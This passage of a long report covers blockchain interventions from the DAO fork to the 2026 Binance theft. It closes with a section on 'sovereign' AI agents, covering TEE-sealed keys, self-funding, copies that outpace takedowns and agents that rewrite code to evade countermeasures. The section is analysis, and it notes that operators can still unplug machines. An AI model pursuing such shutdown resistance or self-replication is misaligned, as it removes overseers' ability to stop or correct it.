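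The exchanges caused more trouble for the rescuers than for the thief. The Robin Hood group handed over about 8.1 million ETC to the White Hat Group, which worked with Bity, a Swiss exchange. On 10 August 2016, the White Hat Group and Bity tried to trade about 3 million of it for other currencies without telling The DAO's investors. Poloniex and Kraken froze most of the money. Two days later, the White Hat Group and Bity promised to distribute the ETC to the investors instead. By November 2017, the investors had withdrawn about 7 million ETC, in addition to their refund on Ethereum.

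The DAO lost its money on both chains. Its code remains unaltered on Ethereum Classic, including the bug, but the thief and the rescuers had already drained almost all its ether through its own split function. On that chain, the thief still owned the stolen coins.

### Attacks on the smaller chain

Ethereum Classic's supporters had stayed with the original chain because they wanted a ledger that nobody could alter. But a small chain is easier to alter through a majority attack, also called a 51% attack. The software follows the chain with the most computing work behind it, so someone with more than half of the network's computing power can secretly build a longer chain, publish it later, and replace everyone else's recent blocks.

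Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack* reconstructs an attack that began on 31 July 2020. The attacker first withdrew about 807,000 ETC from an exchange, probably OKEx, and rented computing power for about $192,000. The attacker then sent the coins to other wallets they controlled in secret blocks, and sent the same coins back to the exchange on the public chain. The exchange credited the deposits, which gave the attacker hours to sell the balance and withdraw the proceeds. After about twelve hours, the attacker published the secret blocks, which erased the deposits from the ledger and left the attacker with the coins, worth $5.6 million.

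This was one of three such attacks within a month. ITPro's *Coinbase halts trading of Ethereum Classic after attack* covers an earlier attack, Bitquery's *Ethereum Classic Attack, 8 August* covers the second of 2020, and The Block's *Ethereum Classic was hit with another 51% attack* (2020) covers the third.

| Attack | Blocks replaced | Coins spent twice |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | More than 100 | 219,500 ETC ($1.1 million) |
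| 31 July to 1 August 2020 | 3,615 | 807,260 ETC ($5.6 million) |
| 5 to 6 August 2020 | 4,236 | About 238,000 ETC ($1.68 million) |
| 29 August 2020 | More than 7,000 | Unknown |

The attacks on Ethereum Classic were cheap because Ethereum's miners used the same kind of equipment and had about a hundred times as much of it. The Block estimated the theoretical cost of renting enough computing power for an attack at $4,860 an hour for Ethereum Classic and $474,600 an hour for Ethereum.

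Unlike the DAO fork, these attacks were real rollbacks, which removed thousands of blocks that everyone had accepted. But a majority attacker can only cancel or keep out payments, and cannot move other people's coins without their signatures, which the fork did. The attacks followed the software's rules, so "code is law" gives nobody grounds to object to them. After the 2019 attack, the law firm Perkins Coie called immutability "a potentially costly oversimplification" in *Blockchain Attacks and the Fight for Immutability*. That seems fair for a small chain, since the permanence of recent blocks depends on how much it costs to outbid the miners.

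### The old ledger in 2026

In November 2020, Ethereum Classic's developers changed the mining algorithm to make it harder for Ethereum's miners to switch over. A larger change came in September 2022, when Ethereum replaced miners with validators and left their equipment idle. An analyst told Fortune (2022) that miners were moving mainly to Ethereum Classic. The chain's computing power rose from about 2 terahashes (trillion attempts) per second in August 2020 to more than 51 in September 2022, and it passed 300 in 2025. Ethereum Classic is now the largest chain mined with this kind of equipment, so an attacker can no longer rent a small part of a larger chain's equipment to attack it.

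Ethereum Classic has a modest market value. Garza's *Ethereum Classic (ETC) Price Hits $6.95 on Major Exchanges* (2026) puts the total value of ETC at $1.10 billion in July 2026, and Williams's *Ethereum Classic Trading 15.6% Higher Over Last Week (ETC)* (2026) puts it at $1.32 billion in September. Ethereum was already worth more than $28 billion in 2017, over twenty times as much. The July price of ETC was about half the $13.50 that finanzen.ch's *Wie viel Wert mit einer Investition in Ethereum Classic* (2026) gives for November 2025. The network had about 515 nodes in November 2026, and Bitquery, which traced the 2020 attacks, no longer supplies data on it.

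People used the old chain at first. For most of the first nine months, Ethereum had only about 2.5 times as many transactions as Ethereum Classic, though its mining difficulty was roughly ten times as high. Contract calls made up a similar share of transactions on both chains. By late March 2017, Ethereum had up to five times as many transactions. Ethereum Classic's developers have since adopted many of Ethereum's technical upgrades, usually within a year. The old chain therefore also changes its rules by hard fork, and it depends on Ethereum's developers for many of its new features.

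A few miners were enough to keep the ledger going for three days, but after that it needed buyers for its coin. It did not need many developers, a foundation or majority approval to survive. But a copy that keeps running can still lose most of the original's value and use.

### A failed fork or a peaceful settlement

Bitcoin developers had long warned that a disputed hard fork could leave two competing currencies, and some people saw Ethereum Classic as proof. Right after the fork, Brian Armstrong, the head of Coinbase, declared that hard forks were nothing to fear and did not result in multiple coins. Within days he indicated that he had spoken too soon. The entrepreneur Erik Voorhees told Motherboard that the best outcome for Ethereum would be for one chain's price and computing power to fall toward zero, which he thought would happen eventually.

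The split caused harm. Exchanges paid out coins they did not owe, ordinary users had to learn how to separate their balances, and the attacker kept a large amount of money. Each chain also had fewer miners than a single chain would have had.

But many of these problems were avoidable. When Bitcoin split in the summer of 2017, the developers of the new currency, Bitcoin Cash, expected both chains to last and made their transactions incompatible with the old ones from the start. The weakness of the smaller chain is harder to avoid, because its miners' income depends on the price of its coin.

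An advantage of the split was that each side got the ledger it wanted without forcing the other to give in. Wiz concluded within days that both chains could coexist peacefully, and CoinDesk noted that some people welcomed the minority's chance to build its own system. Six years later, the old chain helped settle another dispute. Fortune reported that when Ethereum was about to abandon mining, Buterin told a conference in Paris that people who liked mining should use Ethereum Classic, "a totally fine chain".

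A split works well for things that people can copy. After the fork, every holder's ether and every contract existed on both ledgers, so nobody had to give those up. The name, the miners' machines, the developers' time and most of the customers could not be copied, and the majority got the larger share of each. For holders who disagreed about principle, the split was a better settlement than a vote that bound the losers. It was a poor way to deal with the theft, because the attacker needed only one of the two ledgers to survive to get paid.

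## Later attempts to stop contracts or freeze funds, 2017 to 2026

In November 2017, less than sixteen months after the DAO fork, a faulty contract on Ethereum locked people out of another large sum. They asked for a similar rescue and did not get one. Ethereum has never repeated the fork, but several other networks have since used the methods used in 2016 to freeze or recover stolen money, some within a few hours.

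### Half a million ether behind a deleted program

Parity Technologies, the company behind the Parity client, also wrote a wallet contract for groups that want several people to sign each payment. To save gas, each group's wallet contained only a little code and ran the rest from one shared contract, the library. Parity put a new version of the library on the ledger in July 2017, after a thief exploited a bug in the old one.

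The programmers had written the library as if it were a wallet itself, with an owner who could delete it, but nobody had claimed ownership. On 6 November a user known as devops199 called the function initWallet, became the owner, and deleted the library. According to the law firm Proskauer, somebody had pointed out the flaw in early August and advised Parity to call initWallet itself. Parity explained, in an account quoted by the security company Sophos, that it had taken the advice as a suggested enhancement and left the change for a later update.

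The accidental deletion disabled 587 wallets holding 513,774 ether. Fortune (2017) reported estimates of their value from $150 million to $280 million. The balances were still on the ledger, but the code for sending them was gone. This was a halt of the code, one of the four ways to stop a contract, and it froze the funds as a side effect. Parity had permanently fixed the library's address in every wallet, so nobody could point the wallets to a replacement. Patrick McCorry, a researcher at University College London, told Fortune that only a hard fork could bring the library back.

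Ethereum's developers removed this danger in a March 2024 upgrade. A contract can now delete its code only in the transaction that created it.

### Why Ethereum did not fork again

In April 2018, *Restore Contract Code at 0x863DF6BFa4469f3ead0bE8f9F2AAE51c91A907b4* (5chdn, 2018) proposed putting a corrected library that nobody could claim or delete at the old address. 5chdn was the username of Afri Schoedon, who worked for Parity. On 16 April, an editor added the proposal to Ethereum's numbered proposals as EIP-999, which made it an official document for discussion but did not approve the change.

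EIP-999 was in some ways more modest than the DAO fork. It would have changed the code at one address, whereas the fork changed the balances at more than a hundred, and it would have moved no ether. The wallets' owners would have recovered their money by signing for it themselves, and there was no thief with a competing claim. But in an ether-weighted vote that month, about 55% opposed the proposal and 39% supported it, with the rest indifferent. In the same kind of vote in 2016, 87% had supported the fork.

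Opponents explained their reasons in *EIP-999*, a discussion on the developers' forum Ethereum Magicians. One participant asked how many other people had lost ether through mistakes, and argued that if only some were rescued, someone would have to choose who got their ether back and would be offered bribes. The same participant pointed out how much Parity and Polkadot had to gain. Parity was building Polkadot, a new blockchain, and the foundation behind the project owned roughly three fifths of the locked ether.

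Another contributor to *EIP-999* thought the appearance of a rescue mattered as much as its technical merits. Blockchains had become popular partly because people distrusted banks and governments, and a special favor for a well-connected company would look like what those people wanted to escape.

People also argued about the procedure. One side said EIP-999 had followed the existing rules for proposals, while a participant in *EIP-999* replied that requests like this one came from a deficiency in those rules. The rules covered how to write, number and publish a proposal, but not who should decide whether somebody deserved a rescue.

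An earlier draft Ethereum Improvement Proposal had tried to supply such a rule. It set out a common format for recovery requests, objective standards for judging them, and a short list of corrections that client software could apply at a given block. It described recovery proposals as "almost never successful" because people made them ad hoc and judged them subjectively. The draft was close to the written standard that critics of the DAO fork had asked for, but it was no more popular than EIP-999. In February 2018 Yoichi Hirai, an editor of these proposals, resigned because he feared that approving the draft could break Japanese law.

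In *EIP-999*, someone who had worked on that draft reported finding only two remedies that did not need a fork. An insurer could pay for past losses, or the victims could receive tokens representing their locked ether and sell them to anyone willing to bet on a later rescue. The writer doubted that investors would fund an insurer that took on huge liabilities on its first day. The tokens would have spread the loss without undoing it. Nobody adopted either idea, and the ether is still locked. At $1,579 per ether, the early December 2026 price shown in CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026), it would be worth about $810 million.

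The Parity loss was about as large in dollars as The DAO's. But the locked ether was only about half a percent of the supply, compared with 15% in The DAO, so far fewer of the people who had to agree to a fork were victims. There was also no deadline. In 2016, supporters of the fork could say that a thief would collect the money within weeks unless people acted, whereas a rescue of the Parity ether could wait indefinitely. Parity had written the faulty code and ignored a warning about it. By 2018, Ethereum Classic had also shown that a disputed fork could leave two currencies.

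The signals that had helped people coordinate in 2016 were also missing. Geth's developers did not ship the change as a default, and the pools and exchanges did not announce that they would follow it. An operator who supported EIP-999 therefore had good reason to think installing it would leave her on a chain almost nobody used.

Two cases are too few to tell which difference mattered most. A third came in February 2025, when North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion, almost all of it in ether, from the exchange Bybit. This case had both a thief and an urgent reason to act. Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of BitMEX, publicly asked whether Buterin would support a rollback, but Ethereum did not fork. Tim Beiko, who coordinated Ethereum's developers, said that The DAO's ether had been stuck for a month, while Bybit's thieves could spend the stolen ether immediately. By the time anyone had written and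 distributed a new client, much of that ether would have belonged to other people, and taking it back would have harmed them.

### Buterin's case against rescues

In 2023 Buterin, who had supported the DAO fork, argued that applications should not count on the whole community to change or split the ledger if something goes wrong for them. In *Don't overload Ethereum's consensus*, he called a blockchain community's social consensus "a fragile thing" (Buterin, 2023). He did not object to people using validators or their deposits for additional purposes.

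For example, a contract that takes bets on an election needs a source for the result. Its designers could let ether holders vote on the result and promise that, if the voters lie, the community will fork Ethereum to a version with the true one. This would make lying pointless, but everyone who runs a node would have to take a side in any disputed election that people had bet on. If they disagreed, Ethereum could split over a question unrelated to whether its transactions are valid.

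CryptoPotato lists other proposals of this kind, including one to use a soft fork of Ethereum to rescue layer-2 networks, which process transactions separately and use Ethereum to settle them. Buterin thought it was natural for a project to want such a guarantee, but he thought the result could easily conflict with the community's goals. For price data, he preferred systems that rely on votes by trusted participants or validators, without a promise to fork if the vote goes wrong.

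This argument goes further than the objections to EIP-999, which concerned fairness to other victims. Buterin argues that even a fair rescue would encourage later projects to become too large for Ethereum's users to let fail. But his essay is only advice, and node operators can still install software that departs from it, as they could in 2016. Nobody has tested the advice against a loss as large as The DAO's. The same share of the ether supply today would be about 18 million ether, roughly 45 times what the thieves took from Bybit.

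### A state against a program without an owner

Governments can punish people for dealing with a contract, even though they can't install software on Ethereum's nodes. In August 2022 the US Treasury made it illegal for Americans to use the contracts of Tornado Cash, the mixing service, by putting their addresses on the sanctions list. Block producers who obeyed only delayed the transactions, and other companies did more to keep users away. GitHub, the site where programmers share code, took down the project's pages, and companies that run nodes for wallet users stopped passing on calls to the listed addresses. Circle, which issues the dollar token USDC, froze the USDC held at those addresses. Most of these measures cut the contracts off, which is the mildest of the four ways to stop a contract.

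They worked well against people who wanted to obey the law, and most users left for good, but they worked less well against thieves. In April 2026, after hackers robbed a company called KelpDAO, the investigator ZachXBT traced the attackers' starting money to Tornado Cash, according to BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH*.

Six users sued the Treasury, with funding from the exchange Coinbase. The law behind the sanctions lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest, so the judges had to decide whether the contracts qualified. As the law firm BCLP explains, the district court gave special weight to the Treasury's definition of "property" and ruled that the contracts were property. It reasoned that a group of token holders ran Tornado Cash and had an interest in the contracts because the contracts earned it revenue.

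The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed this on 26 November 2024, as Levin, McDonald and colleagues report in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer*. Earlier that year the Supreme Court had told judges to stop deferring to government agencies on what a law means, so the appeals court interpreted "property" for itself. It reasoned that property is something a person can own, according to 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024). In 2020 the developers had given up every means of changing the mixing contracts, so nobody could alter them, remove them, or keep anyone else from using them. The court concluded that nobody, including the developers, could own the contracts, and that the Treasury therefore had no power to block them.

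Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) stresses that the ruling covered only immutable contracts. If an operator can update or disconnect a contract, the Treasury may still be able to block it. Developers therefore have an incentive to destroy the off switch they would use in an emergency, because doing so may put the contract out of reach of sanctions.

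The contracts are unchangeable, as the judges described them, only as long as Ethereum's users keep the present rules. The DAO fork emptied a contract that nobody could empty under those rules, and EIP-999 would have replaced the code at an address that nobody controlled. The court's conclusion may still be right, because thousands of people being able to change a program by acting together doesn't make any of them its owner.

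The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. By then prosecutors had also charged the developers, who could not have stopped the contracts. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. A state can deter people from writing such programs or running websites for them, but neither conviction changed how the contracts ran.

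### Networks that can act within hours

Some networks have far fewer block producers than Ethereum, and their developers can reach most of them in an afternoon. In October 2022 a hacker exploited a link between two blockchains started by Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, and created 2 million new BNB, the network's currency. Matthews (2026), in *World’s biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*, puts the value at about $570 million. BNB Chain had 26 active validators at the time. Its developers asked them to stop, and the network halted within hours. The validators restarted it with software that blocked the hacker's address. The hacker still kept about $115 million, mostly by moving it to other blockchains before the halt.

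In May 2025 validators of another network, Sui, froze a thief's funds without stopping other users' payments, as halting the whole network would have done. On 22 May the thief used an arithmetic error in the contracts of Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui, to take about $220 million, then moved some $60 million of it to Ethereum. Later that day many of Sui's validators began to ignore all transactions from the thief's two addresses. Particle.news' *Bybit Report Says 16 Blockchains Can Freeze Funds* puts the amount they froze at about $162 million.

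Sui's validators could filter transactions easily because of how Sui stores money and programs. Everything on the ledger is a numbered object, and every transaction must list the objects it will use before any validator runs it. If the thief's address owns coin 7, the thief can spend it only by signing a transaction that names coin 7. A validator with the thief's address on a list can check the transaction against that list and refuse it at once. Validators with more than two thirds of all deposits must approve a transaction, so validators with slightly more than a third can block it.

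The same method would work on money held by a contract. If a shared fund is object 12, any transaction that takes money from it must list object 12, however many other programs it calls. On Ethereum, a transaction names only the first contract it calls, which is why the 2016 freeze would have forced miners to do unpaid work. Sui's design included from the start the kind of advance list that people had suggested as a fix in June 2016.

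The Cetus case did not really need it, though, because the thief kept the coins at ordinary addresses, and Ethereum's validators can also filter by sender. The small number of validators mattered at least as much. Sui had little more than a hundred, who could agree on a list the same day, and no rule required a public vote first.

Nobody had voted on the freeze, but the validators asked for a vote before taking the money back. Over the following week, validators with 90.9% of the deposits approved an upgrade that let the network move the coins without the thief's signature. The coins went to a wallet that needed signatures from Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security company. The Foundation did not vote with its own deposits. The measure was much like the DAO fork, except that it took a week and did not split the network. Critics questioned how decentralized the network was if a few validators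 could freeze anyone's money by editing a file.

The closest imitation of the 2016 fork took place on Gnosis Chain, a smaller network that runs the same kind of contracts as Ethereum. In November 2025 thieves robbed Balancer, a trading application on several networks. Most of Gnosis Chain's validators adopted a soft fork that froze the stolen money on their network, about $9.4 million, and in December they recovered it with a hard fork. Ethereum's developers had planned the same two steps in 2016 but had to abandon the freeze.

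### How many networks have a switch

Bybit (2025) published a survey of these powers that November, after its own loss. Its researchers used AI to search the code of 166 networks, then checked the results by hand. They found that 16 networks could already freeze funds and another 19 could do so after small changes, together about a fifth of those examined.

Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues* describes three methods of blocking addresses. Some networks have a public list of blocked addresses in the client software, so anyone can read it, but changing it requires installing an update. VeChain's developers introduced this method in 2019, according to ForkLog, and BNB Chain uses it too. On other networks, including Sui and Aptos, each validator keeps a private list in a settings file, which is quicker to change and harder for outsiders to see. One network,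 HECO, keeps its list in a contract on the ledger.

Ethereum is not on ForkLog's list of 16 or among the 19 others, although its users carried out the best-known seizure. The survey looked for code that was already there or needed only small changes, whereas Ethereum's users in 2016 were willing to install new code. The count therefore shows how many networks could act quickly, without first having to persuade thousands of people, and a low count does not mean that the rest are beyond anyone's control. Arbitrum, a layer-2 network on top of Ethereum, was among the 19 that the researchers thought could easily add a freeze, and it added one five months later.

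### Moving a thief's money without a signature

On 18 April 2026 hackers stole tokens worth about $292 million from KelpDAO. They deposited the tokens as collateral with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed ether against them. About 30,766 of this ether, worth $71 million, ended up at an address on the Arbitrum network. The network's Security Council, twelve people elected by holders of its ARB tokens, can change its core contracts in an emergency. According to Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* (2026), nine of the twelve voted to act.

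Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes the method. Messages from Ethereum reach Arbitrum through a contract on Ethereum called the inbox, and Arbitrum relies on it to identify each sender correctly. The council did the following in a single transaction:

1. It replaced the inbox's code with a version that could send a message in another person's name.
2. It sent a message that appeared to come from the thief's address and transferred the ether to a new address.
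3. It restored the original code.

Arbitrum's software then carried out the transfer as if the thief had signed it. The nodes applied their usual rules to a message that the council had made to look genuine, so nobody had to install an update. Nine people with the right keys had moved the funds without the kind of hard fork that was needed in 2016.

In the terms used for The DAO, this was first a seizure, because the council took the ether out of the thief's account before locking it. The council called it a freeze, and the ether cannot move without a further decision by Arbitrum's token holders. The council's notice dates the transfer to 21 April. But The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. New York time that day, so the transfer must have taken place at 11:26 p.m. on the 20th, about two days after the theft.

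NewsBTC objected that a governing body had overridden the normal finality of money on a blockchain. The council answered that it had acted on information from law enforcement about the thief's identity and had considered the integrity of the network. Outsiders can't easily judge this defense without seeing that information. The seizure recovered about a quarter of the loss. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that the attackers then began moving money from Ethereum to Bitcoin, which has no such council.

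### The Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency theft so far. TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) attributes it to TraderTraitor, a North Korean group, and the FBI later did the same. The stolen money included many kinds of coins on ten blockchains, so the theft shows which coins someone was able to stop.

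*Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026) gives a timeline based on TRM's data. The thieves began at 20:05 UTC. At 21:01, 37 minutes after their largest transfers, Tether, the company behind the dollar token USDT, froze 971 million USDT. Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later, and two smaller issuers of dollar tokens followed soon after 22:00. These companies had written a blocking function into their tokens' contracts, so each could freeze funds with one transaction and without anyone else's agreement.

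Arbitrum is the only network on the list. At 00:08 its Security Council used the method from April again and moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, together worth about $30 million, out of the thieves' reach. This took four hours, compared with two days in April. Nobody blocked the 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin that the thieves still held, worth about $2.4 billion. Ripple, a company with close ties to the XRP network, could freeze its own dollar token but not the stolen XRP, worth $296 million.

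By half past midnight, companies and the council had frozen about $2.7 billion, or 42% of the stolen funds. Novaknown puts the figure for Bybit at about 3% and attributes the difference to the types of assets stolen. Most of Binance's losses that anyone could freeze were in tokens with an issuer, while Bybit had lost mainly ether.

The thieves knew this and accepted losses to get out of such tokens. They sold 325 million USDT for about 122,300 ether, paying roughly $2,650 per ether when the market price was no more than $2,350. They also deposited 60 million USDT at Aave and borrowed 19,760 ether against it, so they could keep the ether even if Tether froze the deposit. The data firm Bitquery estimates that bad prices cost the thieves about $119 million in total. The risk of a freeze can therefore cost thieves money even when the freeze comes too late, because they have to sell in a hurry.

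The FBI then tried to widen the blockade by publishing the thieves' addresses and asking the industry to block any money that came from them (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The request went to node operators as well as exchanges (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). A commentator, crypto research regulation lab (2026), pointed out that the FBI had not said which law required operators to comply. The FBI had specifically addressed the operators of THORChain, a network for swapping coins between blockchains. Several platforms answered that they were decentralized and could not stop anyone from making transactions.

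For some networks that answer is doubtful. Bybit's researchers had counted THORChain among the 19 that could add a freeze function with small changes. A platform in that position can't truthfully say it is unable to build one, even if it has none today. Its operators would need to agree, and some may refuse on principle or because they earn fees from the swaps.

Even operators who were willing to act had trouble keeping up with the thieves. The analysis firm Elliptic told The Record that the thieves had used about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains and moved the money to a new wallet every 25 seconds. At that speed, a list of their addresses goes out of date almost immediately. Elliptic's co-founder Tom Robinson thought the thieves were using ordinary automation under human supervision, not an AI agent.

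By 12 November the US had seized more than $1.2 billion of the stolen money, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026). Binance had to ask Arbitrum's token holders for the rest of its ether on Arbitrum, as the Taiwanese site 蕃新聞 describes in *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026). Binance expected the procedure to take about 49 days, including two weeks of voting on the ledger and 18 days of waiting and processing before anyone could carry out the result. It promised to compensate the council's members and others without limit if they were sued, and to suspend the request if a court forbade the transfer. CoinLab reports that by early December holders had cast 160.6 million ARB in favor, more than the 150 million needed for the vote to count.

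The council took the money in four hours, and returning it to its former owner will take about seven weeks. Acting first and debating later has some merit, because a thief could move the money during the debate. But the token holders could discuss only what should happen to the money after it was taken. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, wrote that the episode raised new questions about who controls upgrades to the network. The council could move an honest user's ether without a signature, just as it moved the thief's, so users have to trust it not to.

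The table compares these cases with the DAO fork. "Time taken" is the time from the theft or accident to the main intervention, unless noted otherwise.

| Case | Who acted | Time taken | Sense of stopping | Outcome | Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Most of Ethereum's users, by hard fork | 33 days | Funds taken away | Investors got refunds; the thief kept the coins on the old ledger | A minority stayed on the old ledger |
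| Parity wallets, 2017 | One user, by accident | Two function calls | Code halted, funds frozen | 513,774 ether still locked | 39% of the vote favored a rescue |
| Tornado Cash, 2022 | US Treasury, then private companies | Days after the sanctions | Cut off from users | Use fell sharply; the contracts kept running; sanctions lifted in 2025 | Users sued and won |
| BNB Chain, 2022 | Validators, at the developers' request | Hours | Whole network halted, then funds frozen | About $115 million of $570 million got away | Complaints about central control |
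| Cetus on Sui, 2025 | Validators | Hours to freeze, a week to approve the seizure | Funds frozen, then taken away | About $162 million recovered | 9% of deposits did not back the seizure |
| Balancer on Gnosis Chain, 2025 | Validators, by soft fork and hard fork | About seven weeks to the hard fork | Funds frozen, then taken away | About $9.4 million recovered | Dispute over the precedent |
| KelpDAO on Arbitrum, 2026 | Nine of twelve council members | Two days | Funds taken away, then locked | $71 million of $292 million secured | Objections that the council overrode finality |
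| Binance, 2026 | Token issuers and Arbitrum's council | About an hour for the issuers, four hours for the council | Funds frozen; on Arbitrum, taken away and locked | $2.7 billion stopped in the first hours; $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin out of reach | Some platforms said they could not block anyone |

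## AI agents on decentralized infrastructure, 2024 to 2026

The DAO followed fixed rules, and people planned and supervised the Binance theft. Since 2024, developers have been connecting language models to the same networks, so that software can choose what to do with money as well as move it. These AI agents repeatedly give a language model information, such as prices or messages, and carry out the action it picks. Some developers also try to build agents that nobody can interrupt. A *sovereign agent* holds its own keys and money, and no single party can switch it off. It still has *stop points*, parties or components whose refusal or failure would halt it. The number depends on how its developer builds it.

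### Five layers of an agent

An agent that collects donations in ether and passes them on to charities needs a wallet, which consists of a private key and software that signs transactions with it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026) compares this key with the access codes that web services issue to programs. A web service can limit or cancel a code, but whoever holds a private key controls the money, so no bank can close the agent's account. But if the developer kept a copy of the key, she can empty the wallet, and so can anyone who breaks into the computer that stores the key.

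A wallet also does nothing to keep the agent running. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the belief that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among the field's misconceptions. The paper distinguishes the ability to act on learned judgment, which AI agents already have, from the ability to resist tampering and shutdown, which smart contracts have. A wallet adds neither. It lets the agent pay without a person's approval, but whoever runs the agent's servers can still switch them off.

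The developer can instead put the money into a smart contract, along with rules such as a limit on each donation. A contract has no private key to copy or steal, and the developer keeps control only if she writes a function that gives it to her. But the contract cannot run the language model, because every node would have to repeat the calculation. Allen and colleagues estimate that computing on a blockchain costs several orders of magnitude more than using a cloud service.

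The model therefore runs on rented computers. An ordinary cloud company can close the agent's account. A decentralized physical infrastructure network (DePIN), such as io.net or Phala, sends jobs to machines owned by many independent people and pays the owners in tokens. If one owner refuses the job, another can take it. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) points out that an agent can already buy computing this way, and that Venice.ai sells access to language models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. Unlike a contract, the agent has to keep paying to stay running.

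The owner of a rented machine could read an agent's key from memory or change the agent's instructions. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this by sealing off part of the processor. The agent creates its key inside the sealed part, and neither the machine's owner nor the developer sees it. The processor also issues an *attestation*, a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the program it is running. A contract can check the attestation and reject any answer that did not come from the expected program.

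A TEE cannot stop the owner from switching off the machine. A key that exists in only one sealed machine is lost with that machine, so designers need a safe way to pass the key to another. Allen and colleagues also describe a rollback attack, in which the owner interrupts the agent and restarts it from an earlier saved state, erasing whatever it had stored since. A blockchain can prevent this by recording the latest state, but they report that designers often connect the TEE and the blockchain incorrectly.

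The remaining layer is the language model. If a company offers a model only over the internet, it can refuse to serve the agent. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy of an open-weight model, whose developers have published its parameters, so an agent that uses one does not depend on a single supplier.

An agent that needs all five layers stops when any one of them fails. Suppose each layer has a 95% chance of lasting a year, independently of the others. The agent then has a 0.95⁵, or about 77%, chance of lasting the year. If each layer has two independent suppliers, each layer's chance rises to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%, and the agent's chance rises to nearly 99%. In this invented example, substitutes matter more than the strength of any single layer. In practice, suppliers may not be independent, since two cloud companies can use the same Intel chips.

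### What counts as sovereign

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) defines sovereignty as "the practical absence of unilateral override power over a system's continued existence", not as a right to rule or to be left alone. It distinguishes this from autonomy, the ability to work without continuous human direction. An agent on a company's cloud service can be highly autonomous, but it is not sovereign because the company can end it at any moment. A program like The DAO, which follows a few rigid rules on a blockchain, has little autonomy but may still be sovereign. The hard fork does not contradict this, because the definition excludes only an override by one party and the fork needed thousands.

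Sovereignty in this sense comes in degrees, which depend on what Hu and Rong call *infrastructural hardness*, "the degree to which underlying technical systems resist unilateral intervention, termination, or collapse". They list six properties that contribute to it:

- many machines in different places run the program;
- the agent alone controls its keys and money;
- changing the rules requires agreement among many participants;
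- the agent has enough resources to do without any one provider;
- nobody can alter the code after its release;
- earlier choices make later changes difficult.

The list has no combined score, so it can show where an agent is weak but cannot rank two agents with different weaknesses.

Hu and Rong worry that nobody will answer for what such an agent does. The owner of a rented machine cannot see inside the TEE, the chip's manufacturer cannot access it remotely, and a cable company carries encrypted traffic without reading it. Each can reasonably say that another party is responsible. This is a serious problem for a regulator who wants to find out what an agent did, but less serious for one who only wants to stop it. Once somebody else has identified the machine, its owner can unplug it without seeing inside the TEE.

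They also overstate how hard it is to intervene at the blockchain layer, writing that validators who refused particular transactions would violate the protocol and face economic penalties. Ethereum has no penalty for leaving a transaction out of a block, and after August 2022 the companies that handled most blocks openly left out Tornado Cash transactions. Sui's validators froze a thief's money within hours.

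Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, start from money instead of infrastructure. They define a self-sovereign agent by four properties:

- *Operational independence*: it carries out tasks without a person supervising it in real time.
- *Resource autonomy*: it earns, manages and spends enough to keep itself running without a fixed sponsor.
- *Persistence*: it can move or copy itself to other computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
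- *Adaptive capability*: it changes its strategy, tools or behavior when conditions change.

They arrange agents on four levels. A level 1 agent can use tools, but a sponsor pays for everything and can end it by canceling its accounts. At level 2 the agent pays its own way. Its expected revenue over a week, say, has to cover the cost of running the model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts:

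E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

Qu and colleagues mention a model that costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week, and a separate agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. An agent with both that cost and that income would have $32 a week left for the other four costs, so a small change in prices would determine whether it broke even. Qu and colleagues thought there was little evidence that agents could support themselves for long, partly because the best agents had completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in a 2025 benchmark. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is a poor guide to what agents can earn now.

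A level 2 agent still stops if its only server stops. A level 3 agent rents more servers and starts copies of itself, and it survives as long as it creates copies faster than others remove them (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). A level 4 agent can also rewrite its own tools and code to get around countermeasures.

The level 3 condition works only if providers remove copies one at a time. If all the copies share a wallet or a model supplier, one decision can stop them together. Qu and colleagues discuss this risk for wallets. A shared wallet would let the developer collect the profits and cut off the funds. A separate wallet for each copy would give the agent the most protection but earn the developer nothing. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to come first, so early self-copying agents may well have an identifiable developer who can cut off their funds.

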